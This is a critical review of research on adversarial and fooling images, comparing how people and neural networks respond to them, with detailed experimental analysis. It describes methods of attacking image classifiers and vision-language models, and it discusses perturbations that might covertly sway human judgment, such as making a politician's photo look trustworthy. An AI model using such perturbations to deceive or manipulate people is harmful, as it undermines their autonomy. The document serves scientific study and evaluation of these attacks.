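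Average agreement can hide large differences between images. In the 48-label experiments, Dujmović and colleagues found very high agreement on a few images, one of which looked like its label, a chain-link fence. Others had a feature or two of the class, such as the repeating rectangles of "computer keyboard". For 21 of the 48 images, they describe agreement as at or below chance. Firestone objected that people did agree with the network on most of the images, and that in one of the experiments 39 were above chance if one ignored statistical significance. But by that measure, an image was above chance if only four of the 174 participants chose the network's label, a threshold as low as the one for a person.

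The network's label looks more popular in one summary of people's choices than in another. Zhou and Firestone report that it was among the five most frequent choices for 63% of the images, against about 10% by chance. Dujmović and colleagues report that its average rank was ninth. For both to be true, its average rank on the remaining images must have been around 20th out of 48, close to the middle of the list. This fits a set in which some images contain clues to the label and others contain almost none.

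### Labels that share a feature

The Bristol group suspected that people were using colour and simple shapes to rule out unlikely labels. If so, people should agree with the network less often when every label offered fits the image's most conspicuous feature. The group chose ten of the 48 patterns and gave each four such labels. For example, AlexNet had labelled an image with a fluorescent orange curve "volcano", and people chose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can involve something of that shape and colour. Another 100 people saw the same ten images with alternatives drawn at random from the 48 original labels.

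People agreed with the network on 49.8% of the images when the alternative labels were random. With the competing labels, they agreed on 28.5%, a statistically significant difference from the 25% expected by chance. The network's confidence in its answer was more than 99%, with 1,000 labels available, including the competing ones.

Firestone objected that this came close to using the same evidence twice, because the experimenters had chosen labels that looked right to them, and other people could be expected to like the same labels. He added that his own experiment with AlexNet's second choice had already shown that agreement falls when the alternatives improve, and that nobody had claimed people would rank the network's label first out of 1,000. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledged the risk of circularity. They said they had avoided alternatives with a related meaning, such as "acoustic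 guitar" for an image labelled "electric guitar", and they did not claim that agreement would be near chance with all 1,000 labels.

The objection means that 28.5% is not an estimate of agreement in general, since a determined experimenter could probably find labels that lower it further. But the experiment was meant to test whether people had identified a volcano or only something orange and curved. A person who recognises a volcano in a photograph does not become unsure when "table lamp" is also on the list, so it was reasonable to choose the alternatives by eye for this purpose.

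Choosing between AlexNet's first and second choices was a less demanding test than it seems. When a network gives its first choice more than 99% of the probability, the second choice has less than 1%, and there is no particular reason to expect people to find it the hardest label to reject. Zhou and Firestone still took the result to mean that people appreciate "deeper features" of the images. In the review, Firestone said that he and Zhou had always regarded their participants as making educated guesses. The Bristol group answered that the experiment with second choices was designed to test that explanation, and that Zhou and Firestone had presented the result as evidence against it. The published text supports the Bristol group on this, although its closing discussion does describe people as picking whichever label suits the image best.

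Unfamiliar labels can lower agreement for reasons unrelated to vision. One of the Bristol experiments offered the label "lesser panda", and Firestone predicted that people would have done better with the more familiar "red panda", since the image had a red patch in the middle. Dujmović and colleagues replied that agreement was equally poor for the familiar labels "cheetah", "golden retriever" and "soccer ball", and that if the word "red" helped people, this would support their own view that people were matching colours. Still, ImageNet's labels were not designed for psychology experiments. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* traces 9% of people's apparent mistakes on ordinary photographs to poor ImageNet labels, and reduces the categories to eight everyday ones so that people can answer quickly.

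### Different images from the same class

Nguyen and colleagues evolved five images for each class, and the network classified all five with about equal confidence. If people recognized penguins the way the network did, any of the five penguin images should look like a penguin to them. To test this, Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people to pick the images that looked most and least like each of ten classes. They then showed one new group the images most often picked as best and another group those most often picked as worst, with four labels to choose from.

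Agreement was well above the chance level of 25% for the best images and significantly below it for the worst. For the class "tile roof", an image used in the previous experiment had produced 75% agreement, while a different one produced about 17%.

In the conference version of this work, *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2019) picked the best and worst images themselves. The eLife reviewers objected, and the group ran the poll in response. Firestone thought the experiment still proved little, because he and Zhou had predicted that attacks would produce a mixture of decipherable and undecipherable images, and anyone who selects the undecipherable ones will find that people cannot decipher them.

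Firestone's argument also applies to the polled images, and it is a fair reason not to treat the worst of them as typical. A random choice from each set of five would have given a better idea of average agreement. But an average would not have shown that people responded very differently to images that the network classified as penguins with equal confidence. What made the network confident therefore cannot have been what made people choose "penguin", and the overlap between them is limited to particular images in the class.

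### Digits, new static and images that fool many networks

The first fooling images that Zhou and Firestone tested all came from networks trained on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues had also evolved images to fool a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and these looked meaningless to the Bristol group. The group showed 198 people four kinds of image, ten of each, with ten labels to choose from. The images were either regular patterns or static, and had fooled either an ImageNet network or a digit network.

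People agreed with the network on about 26% of the ImageNet images. For the digit images, they agreed on 13.5% of the patterns and 10.4% of the static, with chance at 10%. The 13.5% was significantly above chance, and Firestone counted it as support for his position. Dujmović and colleagues attributed it partly to people often answering "0" or "1" regardless of the image, and calculated that agreement on 16 of the 20 images was about 10% once they allowed for this. Even without this adjustment, a 3.5-point advantage over chance is too small to support much of a claim about shared features.

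The conference version included a similar experiment in which participants also rated their confidence in each answer. Their ratings were far below the network's 99.6% for every kind of image. The title of that version, *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*, was too strong for its results, since average agreement with the network exceeded chance for all three kinds of image in this experiment. Agreement ranged from 5% to 59% across the ten ImageNet patterns.

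The Bristol researchers next made new static images by starting with random pixels and adjusting them along the gradient until a network was more than 99% confident that the image belonged to a chosen class. Some images targeted AlexNet and others ResNet-18, a more recent network. On each trial, 200 participants saw three of these images beside five photographs of the target class, and picked the one they thought contained the object. Participants agreed with both networks at the chance level of one in three, and no single image was matched to its class significantly more often than chance.

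Firestone called this the most interesting part of the paper and accepted that it showed chance performance. In the static that Zhou and Firestone had used, by contrast, a faint object is often visible near the centre. Those images came from the evolutionary algorithm, so the method of attack evidently affects whether people can find anything in static.

The reviewers wanted to know whether other networks would recognise the new static. If ResNet-18 could not identify the images made for AlexNet, two networks would differ in the same way, so human failure would not show a special difference between people and machines. The Bristol group responded with another experiment. From 10,000 images that Nguyen had supplied, they chose 20 that at least nine of ten networks gave the same label with high confidence. One group of participants saw the networks' label with three random alternatives. For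 the other group, the experimenters chose competing labels based on what 20 people had said the images looked like.

People chose the network's label well above chance when the alternatives were random, and slightly but significantly below chance when the alternatives were competing labels. Dujmović and colleagues emphasise the second result. They also found that selecting images to which different networks gave the same label barely changed how often people chose that label. If the networks had converged on features that people also use, this selection should have increased agreement. People also agreed more with each other than with the networks.

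The experiment bears on Zhou and Firestone's "knowable noise" conjecture. They predict that people will tend to judge an attack's images to resemble the target class if the changes are visible to a sensor such as the eye, the images keep their effect across changes of view and across systems, and the system under attack recognises ordinary images about as well as people do. The new static is not a counterexample, because nobody showed that it transferred from one network to another. The 20 images that fooled nearly all of the networks come much closer to meeting the conditions. People did see a resemblance to the target class in these images when the alternative labels were random, but they usually chose the alternative when it was based on what other people had seen in the images.

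A decisive test of the conjecture would need a stricter definition of "resemble" and a rule about which images count. Before running the experiment, the first author removed any image that was plainly a picture of its class. This makes sense for a study of adversarial images, since a network that labels a picture of a fence "fence" has made no mistake. But the conjecture concerns what attacks tend to produce, and removing the recognisable results lowers agreement between people and the network by design. The blog post points out that an image that looks to people like the network's label shows only that the network has learned how the class looks, while an image that doesn't look like the label will produce little agreement. The apparent similarity between people and networks therefore depends heavily on where the experimenter draws the line between a fooling image and a crude but ordinary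 picture.

### Whether limited eyesight explains the failures

Zhou and Firestone did not expect people to decipher every adversarial image. They doubted that anyone could find a gibbon in the famous panda image, even in a forced choice. In their view, this may reveal nothing about how people recognise objects. The network receives exact numbers, while a person receives light from a screen through an imperfect eye, and some perturbations are too small even to change the values that a monitor displays. The failure could therefore lie in the eye or the screen rather than in the processes that classify objects. Comparisons between people and machines generally face this problem of separating what a system can do from what the test allows it to show.

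Dujmović and colleagues give two reasons to think that acuity is not the main explanation. First, the same algorithm produced the best and worst penguin images, and nothing about it would keep its effects below the threshold of vision in one image but not in the other. Second, researchers have also fooled networks by changing the colours of a photograph or turning an object to an unusual angle, and people can see these changes but still name the object correctly. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that networks often rely on features that people can see but ignore.

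In the review, Firestone conceded the point for the regular patterns but not for static. As evidence, he cited the retinal layer used by Elsayed and colleagues, arguing that attacks designed around the properties of the eye produce images that people can decipher. That evidence is weak, because neither Elsayed and colleagues nor Veerabadran and colleagues showed a clear benefit from the layer.

Even so, the acuity explanation is plausible for the new static. The images began as random pixels, and a pattern of small coordinated changes is hard to see against strong random variation, although a network can add up the changes over the whole image. People may have failed because they could not see the pattern, or because it would have meant nothing to them even if they had. An experimenter could tell which by making the changes larger until people could certainly see them. People's chance-level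 performance shows that a network can be extremely confident based on information people do not use, but it does not show at which stage of vision they lose that information.

### Recognition or informed guessing

Comparing scores across versions of the task gives some idea of how participants chose labels. If those in the two-label version truly recognised AlexNet's label in some of the 48 patterns and guessed on the rest, they would have to recognise about 48% of the patterns to reach their score of 74%. Participants should then recognise just as many with all 48 labels on the screen and score about 49%, but those in the 48-label version scored 10%.

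Signal detection theory, a standard model of perceptual decisions, fits the results much better. It assumes that each label has a noisy degree of fit with the image and that people choose the label that seems to fit best. If people choose the network's label over one alternative 74% of the time, they should choose it over 47 alternatives only about 12% of the time. This calculation is simplified because it treats all images and all participants alike, but 12% is close to the observed result. Most of the patterns appear to give people a modest reason to prefer the network's label, enough to favor it over a single random alternative but not enough to single out a class.

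Firestone attributed the low score to there being too many labels to read, 48 in all. Participants often answered within a few seconds, so they cannot have considered every option, and he and Zhou had designed the task to be taxing. This may explain part of the drop, but it cannot explain the Bristol result with competing labels, where people had only four to read and still fell nearly to chance.

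Telling people to think like a machine seems to have made no difference. With 48 labels, people who guessed the machine's answer scored 10.1%, and people who answered "What is this?" scored 10.0%. Zhou and Firestone infer that people's own classifications agree with the network's to some extent, and that the result does not depend on a special ability to imagine how machines see. The blog post points out that participants may have chosen the label that looked right to them in both cases. These readings are compatible. Neither requires anyone to have seen a bagel, because the second group also had to choose a label and could not answer that the picture showed nothing.

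Some researchers treat the option to give no label as essential. *Fooling Examples*, a 2023 paper on fooling images, uses a formal definition in which a person may choose a label from a set or answer "unrecognizable", while the classifier must always choose a label. A forced choice requires people to choose a label too. This makes the comparison more equal, as Zhou and Firestone wanted, but it also hides what may be the most important difference between how people and networks respond to fooling images.

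Zhou and Firestone base their interpretation on this difference. People distinguish between looking like a thing and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog, and a snakeskin shoe can look like a snake, without appearing to be one. A network that must always choose a label cannot express this distinction. When it labels a golden blob "bagel", it may only be doing what participants do when they say the blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel. On this view, it is misleading to say that the network mistakes the blob for a bagel.

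The network's confidence is a problem for this comparison. A network that found a weak resemblance to several classes could spread its probability among them, much as people spread their answers over several labels, but this one gave a single class more than 99%. Zhou and Firestone reply that the softmax function exaggerates differences, and that people might also seem highly confident if their choices were treated as votes and put through a similar function. The network's label was indeed the most popular choice for six of the eight original static images. But a suitable scaling can turn almost any lead into 99%, so this argument mainly shows that the network's percentage is a poor measure of certainty. It does not explain why people are drawn to "table lamp" when that label has almost no effect on the network.

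Zhou and Firestone do not claim that their participants recognised most of the images in the ordinary sense, and they doubt that people could have named the target classes without a list of labels. This brings their position considerably closer to the Bristol group's. Both accept that people agree with networks more often than chance on many fooling images, and that the agreement comes from visible features such as colour, curvature and texture. Zhou and Firestone consider this a meaningful similarity that earlier researchers had overlooked, while the Bristol group would expect it from two quite different systems that both associate volcanoes with the colour orange. The evidence favours the Bristol group's view that people made informed guesses from partial clues, but it also supports Zhou and Firestone's modest conclusion that the images contain such clues.

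Later work with ordinary photographs makes it easier to separate guessing from recognition. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected 7,500 unmodified photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong. *When will AI misclassify?* (Nartker, Zhou and Firestone, 2023) reports five experiments using natural images of this kind. A network might label a bird casting a shadow "sundial", or a straw beach umbrella "broom". Participants could predict which photographs machines would misclassify and what the wrong labels would be. They could still do so when the photographs appeared one at a time in a continuous stream, which is closer to how someone might supervise a machine at work.

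Nartker and colleagues suggest that people can judge how difficult an image is to classify, which may be part of this skill, though predicting the particular error requires more. *Do machines fail like humans?* (2026) argues that researchers must account for difficulty before concluding that people and models make similar mistakes. The participants did not need to share the machine's error to predict it. A person can see that the picture shows a bird, notice the shadow, and guess that a network will answer "sundial".

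## Small perturbations viewed without a time limit

Guessing a network's label does not show that a perturbation changed what a person saw, and asking people to name the object in a photograph is not sensitive enough to detect a weak influence. In Experiments 2, 3 and 4 of their 2023 article, Veerabadran and colleagues avoided both problems by giving people a choice that recognizing the original object did not help them make.

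### Pairs made from one photograph

On each trial, participants saw two versions of the same photograph, for instance of an omelette, side by side under a question such as which one looked more like a cat. The images stayed on the screen until the participant pressed a key for left or right. Participants who were insensitive to the perturbations should have picked each version half the time.

Participants worked online at their own pace, with roughly 100 people for each class or pair of classes. Each session had 104 trials, eight of which had an obvious answer, such as an unaltered dog beside an unaltered cat. Failing one of these eight ended the session in Experiments 2 and 3, and failing two ended it in Experiment 4. The researchers asked people to use their own perceptual judgement, but also told them that their answers would be compared with those of a machine doing the same task. This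 may have led some people to think about what a machine would see.

The team computed the perturbations against six networks at once, with pixel budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. Nobody could control the participants' screens or how far away they sat, so the perturbations had to survive changes of view. At every step of the attack, the program rotated the picture by up to 30 degrees, shrank it to as little as half its size and shifted it by up to a quarter of its width, all at random. It then looked for the altered image x′ that solves

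maximize the average over t of log P(target | t(x′)), subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε,

where t stands for one of these random changes of view. An ordinary attack has no such requirement, and perturbations that work from many angles had sometimes resembled their target in earlier research. The results therefore apply to small perturbations designed to transfer, and a typical small perturbation that fools one network might affect people less.

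The targets were coarse classes such as "dog", so the program had to combine the scores of many fine ImageNet classes. If S_i is a network's raw score for fine class i, the score for the coarse class c is

S_c = log Σ_{i in c} exp(S_i) − log Σ_{j not in c} exp(S_j).

This is the logarithm of the odds that the picture belongs to c. ImageNet has 120 dog classes but only seven bottle classes, which would give an attack toward "dog" many more ways to succeed. So when Experiment 4 set the two against each other, the program randomly chose seven dog breeds for each photograph.

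### What each comparison rules out

In Experiment 2, participants saw two versions of a photograph, such as one of a cat, and chose the more cat-like version. The program had altered one to raise the networks' score for "cat" and the other to lower it. The weakness of this design is that the first perturbation might sharpen the picture and the second blur it. In that case, people would choose the sharper cat for reasons that have little to do with what the networks have learned about cats.

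In Experiment 3, people chose between two versions of a photograph that did not show the class named in the question. One version had a perturbation toward "cat", and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right, so a general difference in sharpness or strength could not explain a preference. The unflipped perturbations distorted the images more visibly, which could still explain a preference, but the team's control experiment indicated that people were not choosing on that basis.

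Experiment 4 avoids this problem by perturbing the two versions toward different classes, such as "cat" and "truck", and asking participants about each class in alternating blocks of trials. A habit of picking the stranger-looking version would raise agreement with the networks on one question and lower it equally on the other, so it could not push the average above 50%. The same was true of the "false" condition with flashed photographs. However, the questions make little sense. Participants had to say, for example, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat, and they may have interpreted this in different ways.

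| | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 389 | 396 | 389 |
| Photograph shows | the class in the question | another class | another class |
| Versions compared | toward the class, away from it | toward the class, same pattern mirrored | toward the class, toward a rival class |
| Bias above 50% (95% interval) | 3 to 5 points | 5 to 7 points | 5 to 7 points |
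| Correlation with a held-out network | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Main remaining doubt | sharpening or blurring | visible distortion | odd question |

In all three experiments, people favoured the same version as the networks, and the bias grew with the pixel budget. The bias was reliable for each of the four classes or pairs of classes in every experiment, though its strength varied. No single alternative explanation that remains fits all three designs, so the experiments together provide considerably better evidence than any one of them alone.

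The researchers do not discuss one limitation of Experiment 4. Its four pairs were sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, and elephant and clock, so the choice was always between an animal and a manufactured object. People could have done well by associating soft, irregular texture with animals and straight lines with objects. They would still share this sensitivity with networks, but it would be much cruder than the question about cats suggests. A pair such as cat and dog would have been a harder test.

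The distribution of scores across images in Experiment 4 showed no sign that a handful of unusual pictures had produced the effect. Conspicuous perturbations, such as texture across a plain sky, did not bias people detectably more than less conspicuous ones. Although the perturbations biased comparisons between versions of a picture, people made relatively few errors when classifying single perturbed images, even at 16 levels.

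The correlations in the table measure whether the image pairs that most affected a network also most affected people. They are low, but each pair received only about 25 human answers, so chance alone moves its score by around 10 points and even a perfect predictor would have correlated poorly. However, each correlation covers 1,536 image pairs, evidently from all four budgets. Larger budgets affect both people and networks more, which would produce some correlation even if the network didn't predict which images affect people most at a given budget. The correlations support a link between the effects on networks and on people, but they are weak evidence of how strong it is.

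### Two points for people, 35 for a network

In Experiment 4, people showed a reliable bias even at a budget of two levels, choosing the targeted version on 52% of trials. If the 96 ordinary trials covered the four budgets evenly, each person saw 24 pairs at this budget and chose the targeted version on an average of 12.5 of them, compared with the 12 expected by chance. Nobody could notice this difference in their own answers, and it is detectable only because 389 people gave more than 9,000 answers in total at this budget.

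The reported effect size implies that individual scores varied by about 11 percentage points around the average. Random guessing over 24 trials would by itself produce variation of about 10 points. The data therefore cannot show whether a few people are especially sensitive or everyone has roughly the same tiny bias.

A network that the team had not used to compute the perturbations faced the same choice and picked the targeted version on 85.3% of trials. To see how different people and this network are, suppose that the perturbation determines the answer on a fraction p of trials and that the other answers are coin flips. The rate of targeted choices is then

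p + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2 + p/2.

Setting this equal to 0.52 for people gives p = 0.04, and setting it to 0.853 for the network gives p = 0.71. On this account, the perturbation determines about one in 25 human choices and about seven in ten network choices.

This model is a simplification. A network gives the same answer every time it receives the same pair, so its "coin flips" are pairs on which the attack failed to transfer. For people, it may be more realistic to assume that the perturbation adds a little evidence on every trial, but rarely enough to matter. Under signal detection theory, which describes this case, the two versions differ by about 0.07 standard deviations of the perceptual noise for people and about 1.5 for the network. The network is roughly 20 times as sensitive under either model.

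Inattention doesn't explain much of the gap. If participants had ignored the pictures on a fifth of the trials, their rate on the others would have been 52.5%. Even if they had ignored them on half the trials, it would have been 54%.

Two members of the team, Elsayed and Mozer (2024), add in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. They suggest that someone may see a vase of flowers while some brain activity carries a hint of cat. This is plausible, since psychologists have long known that people can perform above chance on forced choices when they believe they are guessing. But Elsayed and Mozer give no figures for these reports. Without confidence ratings, one cannot tell whether the bias came from trials on which people saw nothing or from the few on which they saw something.

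The 52% result is also the least vulnerable to the objection about educated guesses that Veerabadran and colleagues raise against earlier work. Elsayed and Mozer describe an example at 16 levels as more obviously manipulated. A person who sees a woolly texture in one picture and straight strokes in the other can work out which is supposed to be the sheep. This is much harder at two levels. So although the larger biases are easier to measure, the 52% result, which is the smallest, is the strongest evidence of unnoticed influence.

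### Perturbations from two kinds of network

After using perturbations from a mixed group of networks in Experiments 2 to 4, Veerabadran and colleagues compared two network designs. In a convolutional network, each layer combines information only from neighbouring parts of the picture. A self-attention network divides the picture into patches and updates its description of each patch using a weighted average over all the patches, with weights that depend on their contents. Distant parts of the picture can therefore influence each other within a single layer.

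The team built a pair of convolutional networks and a pair of self-attention networks, trained both pairs on the same 300 million images, and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. The convolutional pair reached 86.3% accuracy and the self-attention pair 86.6%, so a difference in accuracy could hardly explain a difference between their perturbations.

In Experiment 5, 396 people saw two versions of a photograph, one perturbed using each kind of network. Both were perturbed toward the same wrong class by at most 16 levels. People chose the self-attention version as more like that class about 60% to 63% of the time, a much larger preference than any average bias in the earlier experiments.

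The perturbations from the self-attention networks appeared to have more structure, often along the edges of objects in the photograph. To check this, the researchers smoothed each perturbation with a filter that removes noise but keeps strong edges, then used an automatic edge detector to count the edge pieces. The self-attention perturbations contained significantly more. People tended to prefer the version with greater edge strength, although the correlation was only 0.16.

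These findings fit a popular explanation that self-attention networks resemble people more closely because they rely more on shape and less on texture. The team measured this reliance with pictures in which an algorithm had replaced the original textures with those of paintings. The self-attention networks had a shape bias of 46.9%, modestly higher than the convolutional networks' 41.7%.

A less direct comparison gave a much weaker result. The team repeated the design of Experiment 4 with perturbations from each kind of network separately. People chose the targeted class on 52.5% of trials with the self-attention perturbations and 51.5% with the convolutional ones. Both rates were reliably above chance, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.062).

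The two sets of perturbations differed by one point in this design, so it is odd that people preferred one set by more than ten points when they saw them side by side. Part of the reason may be that a direct comparison is more sensitive. But Experiment 5 also lacks the safeguard that made Experiment 4 convincing. Both versions had the same target and participants answered only one question about them, so a general liking for the version with more visible structure would not cancel out. The researchers found no difference in brightness or contrast between the two sets, but participants may still have preferred visible contours. Asking which of the same two pictures looked more like some unrelated class would have helped to test for this preference. Experiment 5 is good evidence that people respond to edges in a perturbation, but weaker evidence that self-attention networks recognize cats in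 a more human way.

### Whether people notice recent attacks

A bias matters more in practice if people cannot tell that a picture has been altered, and how often they can tell varies widely between studies. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, tested an attack on models that answer questions about images. At a budget of 16 levels, it succeeded on 60% of images against GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's most capable models. The researchers also showed viewers 25 perturbed and 25 clean images in random order and asked them to say which were perturbed.

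Viewers flagged 42% of the perturbed images at 16 levels and 27.4% at 8 levels. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that 58% of the images passed the human check at 16 levels, but viewers could detect some of the perturbations. Viewers also labelled 98% of the clean images correctly, so their average accuracy over the two kinds of image was 70%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. At 8 levels, they recognised 93.1% of the clean images, and their average accuracy was about 60%. Because these viewers were cautious about calling an image perturbed, the low share they flagged does not mean that the changes were invisible.

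Redgrave and Czajka's participants flagged perturbed images at much higher rates, including more than 80% of perturbed bird photographs at 8 levels. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Redgrave and Czajka first showed participants an obvious example, then showed them the clean photograph and four perturbed versions of it in the same series, so they could compare the images from memory. Four out of five images were perturbed, so anyone who sensed this had reason to answer "perturbed" more readily. The attacks also differed and may have left more visible patterns.

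Zhao and colleagues' second test shows that perturbations with the same pixel limit can differ greatly in visibility, depending on the attack. Ten people saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a limit of 16 levels, and had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They selected 84% of the images from an attack called AnyAttack, 54% from another, and about 30% from each of the other two. Because the task forced people to select half of the images, these percentages measure relative visibility, not how often people would notice the perturbations.

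Side-by-side viewing should make a perturbation easier to find. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers saw pairs of images and said which one was perturbed or whether both were the same. The perturbations were meant to stop image generators from imitating someone's pictures. At 4 levels, the volunteers were right 35% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three options. They may still have noticed some differences, because anyone unsure could answer "the same" and be marked wrong. Veerabadran and colleagues' participants did not have that option, which is one reason their task could detect a weaker signal.

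### From cat-like to trustworthy

Veerabadran and colleagues end by warning that someone could use perturbations to bias perception or choices in daily life, though they did not test any practical use of their finding. An influence too weak to matter for one person might still be reliable across a population, and a program could produce the images automatically in great numbers. The researchers imagine an attack that makes a politician's photograph look more trustworthy, and say that nobody yet knows whether this is possible.

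Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a member of the team, went further in his talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*. He named targeted manipulation of people as one of his greatest fears about AI in the medium term, and offered the experiments as a reason to take it more seriously. He asked the audience to vote on a pair of images perturbed by two levels and estimated that about 50% more hands went up for the targeted one. This corresponds to a 60–40 split, several times the average bias of 2 to 3 points that he then reported for perturbations of this size. The average is more reliable, because the vote used only one pair of images and audience members could see each other's hands.

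The population argument is correct, but a reliable effect can still be small. If a million people had to choose between two nearly identical photographs, about 520,000 instead of 500,000 would pick the targeted one. Very few real choices are like this. The experiment was designed to remove every other reason for choosing, whereas voters can consider a candidate's party, record and face. Suppose, generously, that a perturbation toward "trustworthy" worked as well on undecided voters as the one toward "cat" did in the experiment, and that 5% of voters were otherwise indifferent. The overall result would shift by 5% of two percentage points, or 0.1 points. Such a shift could decide an extremely close election, but using a slightly better photograph of the candidate could also have that effect.

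There is also no evidence yet that results for "cat" extend to trust. To the extent that a perturbation toward "cat" works, it does so because networks trained on photographs of cats have learned visible features that people also associate with cats. An attacker who wanted to increase trust would need a network that had learned what makes a face look trustworthy, and those features would have to survive as tiny changes to pixels. First impressions of faces seem predictable enough to attempt this. *Subjective Face Transform using Human First Impressions* (2023) edits faces to make them look more trustworthy, dominant or attractive. For the study, 54 people compared pairs of faces and answered questions such as which one they found more trustworthy.

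The same question would work for perturbations with a strict limit on pixel changes, but it would need many more answers. The face study collected three per pair, which may be enough for edits that people can see. Detecting a bias of two percentage points with 80% probability would take about 4,900 independent judgements. An online study could collect that many, and a negative result would be as useful as a positive one.

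The closest political evidence comes from research on subliminal messages. Weinberger and Westen (2008), in *RATS, We Should Have Used Clinton*, flashed the word "RATS" too briefly for participants to notice and found that it led them to rate an unknown politician more negatively. In a second experiment, a hidden photograph of Bill Clinton affected ratings of Gray Davis, then the governor of California and facing a recall vote. Unlike a perturbation at two levels, however, these stimuli had an obvious meaning for anyone who could see them long enough. Several well-known findings in the wider priming literature have also failed to replicate, so this work gives the warning only limited support.

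Press coverage sometimes extended the finding beyond the experiments. Veerabadran and colleagues did not test watermarks, but The Decoder wrote in *Human perception can be subtly influenced by watermarked AI images* that watermarks in AI-generated images could make people think of cats. A watermark has to be detectable by a program, but there is no reason for it to push people toward a particular class unless someone designs it to. The Decoder acknowledged that Google DeepMind's watermarking system might work differently from the study's perturbations.

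Sohl-Dickstein's broader fear, that an AI could generate video, sound and text for one particular person, doesn't depend on these results. Such material wouldn't be limited to small pixel changes and could persuade people through what it openly shows. The experiments offer little guidance about how dangerous it would be, because they measured influence with almost every ordinary means of persuasion removed.

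### The state of replication

No independent group appears to have published a direct replication of Experiments 2 to 5. The participants' responses are publicly available, so others could at least check the analysis. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues' *Author Correction*, published in January 2024, concerns image credits and missing references. The team repeated Experiment 4 with perturbations from two new sets of networks and again found a small bias in the predicted direction. This makes a chance result unlikely, but it cannot reveal a problem common to all of the team's methods.

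Independent researchers had already tested people without a time limit, using a different question. In *Human Decisions on Targeted and Non-Targeted Adversarial Samples*, Harding, Rajivan and colleagues showed perturbed handwritten digits to two groups of 300 people. When a targeted attack changed a limited number of pixels, people named 94.2% of the perturbed digits correctly, compared with 96.8% of the clean ones. When an untargeted attack changed pixels throughout the image, accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.7%. The untargeted attack's changes were on average more than five times as large, so the difference may have nothing to do with targeting.

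People in the first group also rated how similar a perturbed digit was to its original, and their ratings fell steadily as the perturbation grew. They noticed the changes without misreading the digits. Harding and colleagues therefore cautioned against using accuracy alone to infer that people are insensitive to perturbations. However, they did not test whether people's mistakes matched the network's, which a replication of the 2023 result would require.

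Gaziv and colleagues found that small perturbations generated using standard networks barely changed how people categorized objects in ordinary photographs. This is compatible with a two-point bias in paired comparisons, and Veerabadran and colleagues' participants also seldom misclassified single images.

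## Perturbations designed with adversarially trained networks

Perturbations computed from standard networks rarely change what people say a photograph shows. Gaziv and colleagues obtained far larger effects by using adversarially trained networks instead. Most people who saw the resulting images named a different animal from the one in the original photograph. When the effect is this large, it is unclear whether people are mistaken or are correctly describing a picture that now shows something else.

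The team had several reasons to try adversarially trained networks. Perturbations that change these networks' outputs often look meaningful to researchers, and recordings from monkey neurons suggested that the visual system is about as sensitive to small perturbations as the networks are. The networks also remain vulnerable to slightly larger perturbations. If they closely resemble human vision, people should share this weakness, and earlier experiments could have missed it by using perturbations computed from the wrong networks.

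### Four guides and nine categories

Gaziv and colleagues call the network that designs a perturbation the "guide". Their four guides were all ResNet50 convolutional networks and differed only in training. One had standard training, and the other three were trained adversarially with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The images shown to participants had separate pixel budgets, which ranged from 0.1 to 50.

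The photographs showed dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, monkeys, fish, crabs and insects. For each one, the program made a "disruption" image by lowering the guide's probability for the correct class, regardless of which class replaced it. It also made eight targeted images, one for each wrong class. The photographs were sampled at random, and no experimenter selected or altered the perturbations. The results therefore apply to ordinary photographs, whereas the 2018 flashed-image experiment kept only photographs on which the attack had fooled all ten networks.

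The participants were 119 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds and covered about 6 degrees of the visual field. A blank grey screen followed, with no mask. Nine labelled buttons then appeared in a ring, in a new order each time, and participants had unlimited time to choose the category that best described the image.

### From disruption to a chosen category

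At a pixel budget of 30, the guide trained at budget 3 produced images for which about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. Perturbations of the same size from the standard guide had little effect. The guides trained at budgets 1 and 10 were both less effective than the one trained at 3, which suggests that an intermediate amount of adversarial training works best.

The 90% figure does not by itself show that people saw a different animal, because an attack that made every photograph unrecognisable would produce about the same figure. Someone who presses one of nine buttons at random will miss the original category 89% of the time (eight times out of nine).

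The targeted images rule out that explanation for most of the effect. At a budget of 30, people chose the class that the perturbation targeted 60% of the time. They misclassified 11.6% of the unaltered photographs, an average of about 1.5% for each of the eight wrong classes. This average is a better baseline than the 11% chance level that Gaziv and colleagues use, because people who recognize an image do not answer at random. Perturbations made with the standard guide had no targeted effect.

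To test whether any method of mixing some dog into a picture of a frog would work as well, the team blended each photograph with a randomly chosen photograph of the target class. The median distance between two of these photographs is about 132, so a budget of 30 allows a blend of about 77% frog and 23% dog. At that budget, people chose the target no more often than they did for unaltered photographs. The target's share of answers passed 10% at a budget of 47 with blending, compared with 9 with the guide trained at budget 3. Most of a blend's budget is used on differences unrelated to the animal, such as replacing a pond with a carpet, while the guide's changes can be concentrated on the parts of the frog that most easily become parts of a dog.

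The effect also occurred with other starting images. The success rate was 51% for photographs of the same nine animals from another source, 55% for arbitrary photographs (including some taken with a smartphone), and 70% for images of random noise. The last figure is the hardest to interpret, because noise contains no animal to compete with the target. Gaziv and colleagues acknowledge that for some classes the images made from noise were often unconvincing. People still had to press one of nine buttons, so a faint hint of wings may have been enough to make "bird" the best guess, much as orange curves had suggested "volcano" in the fooling images.

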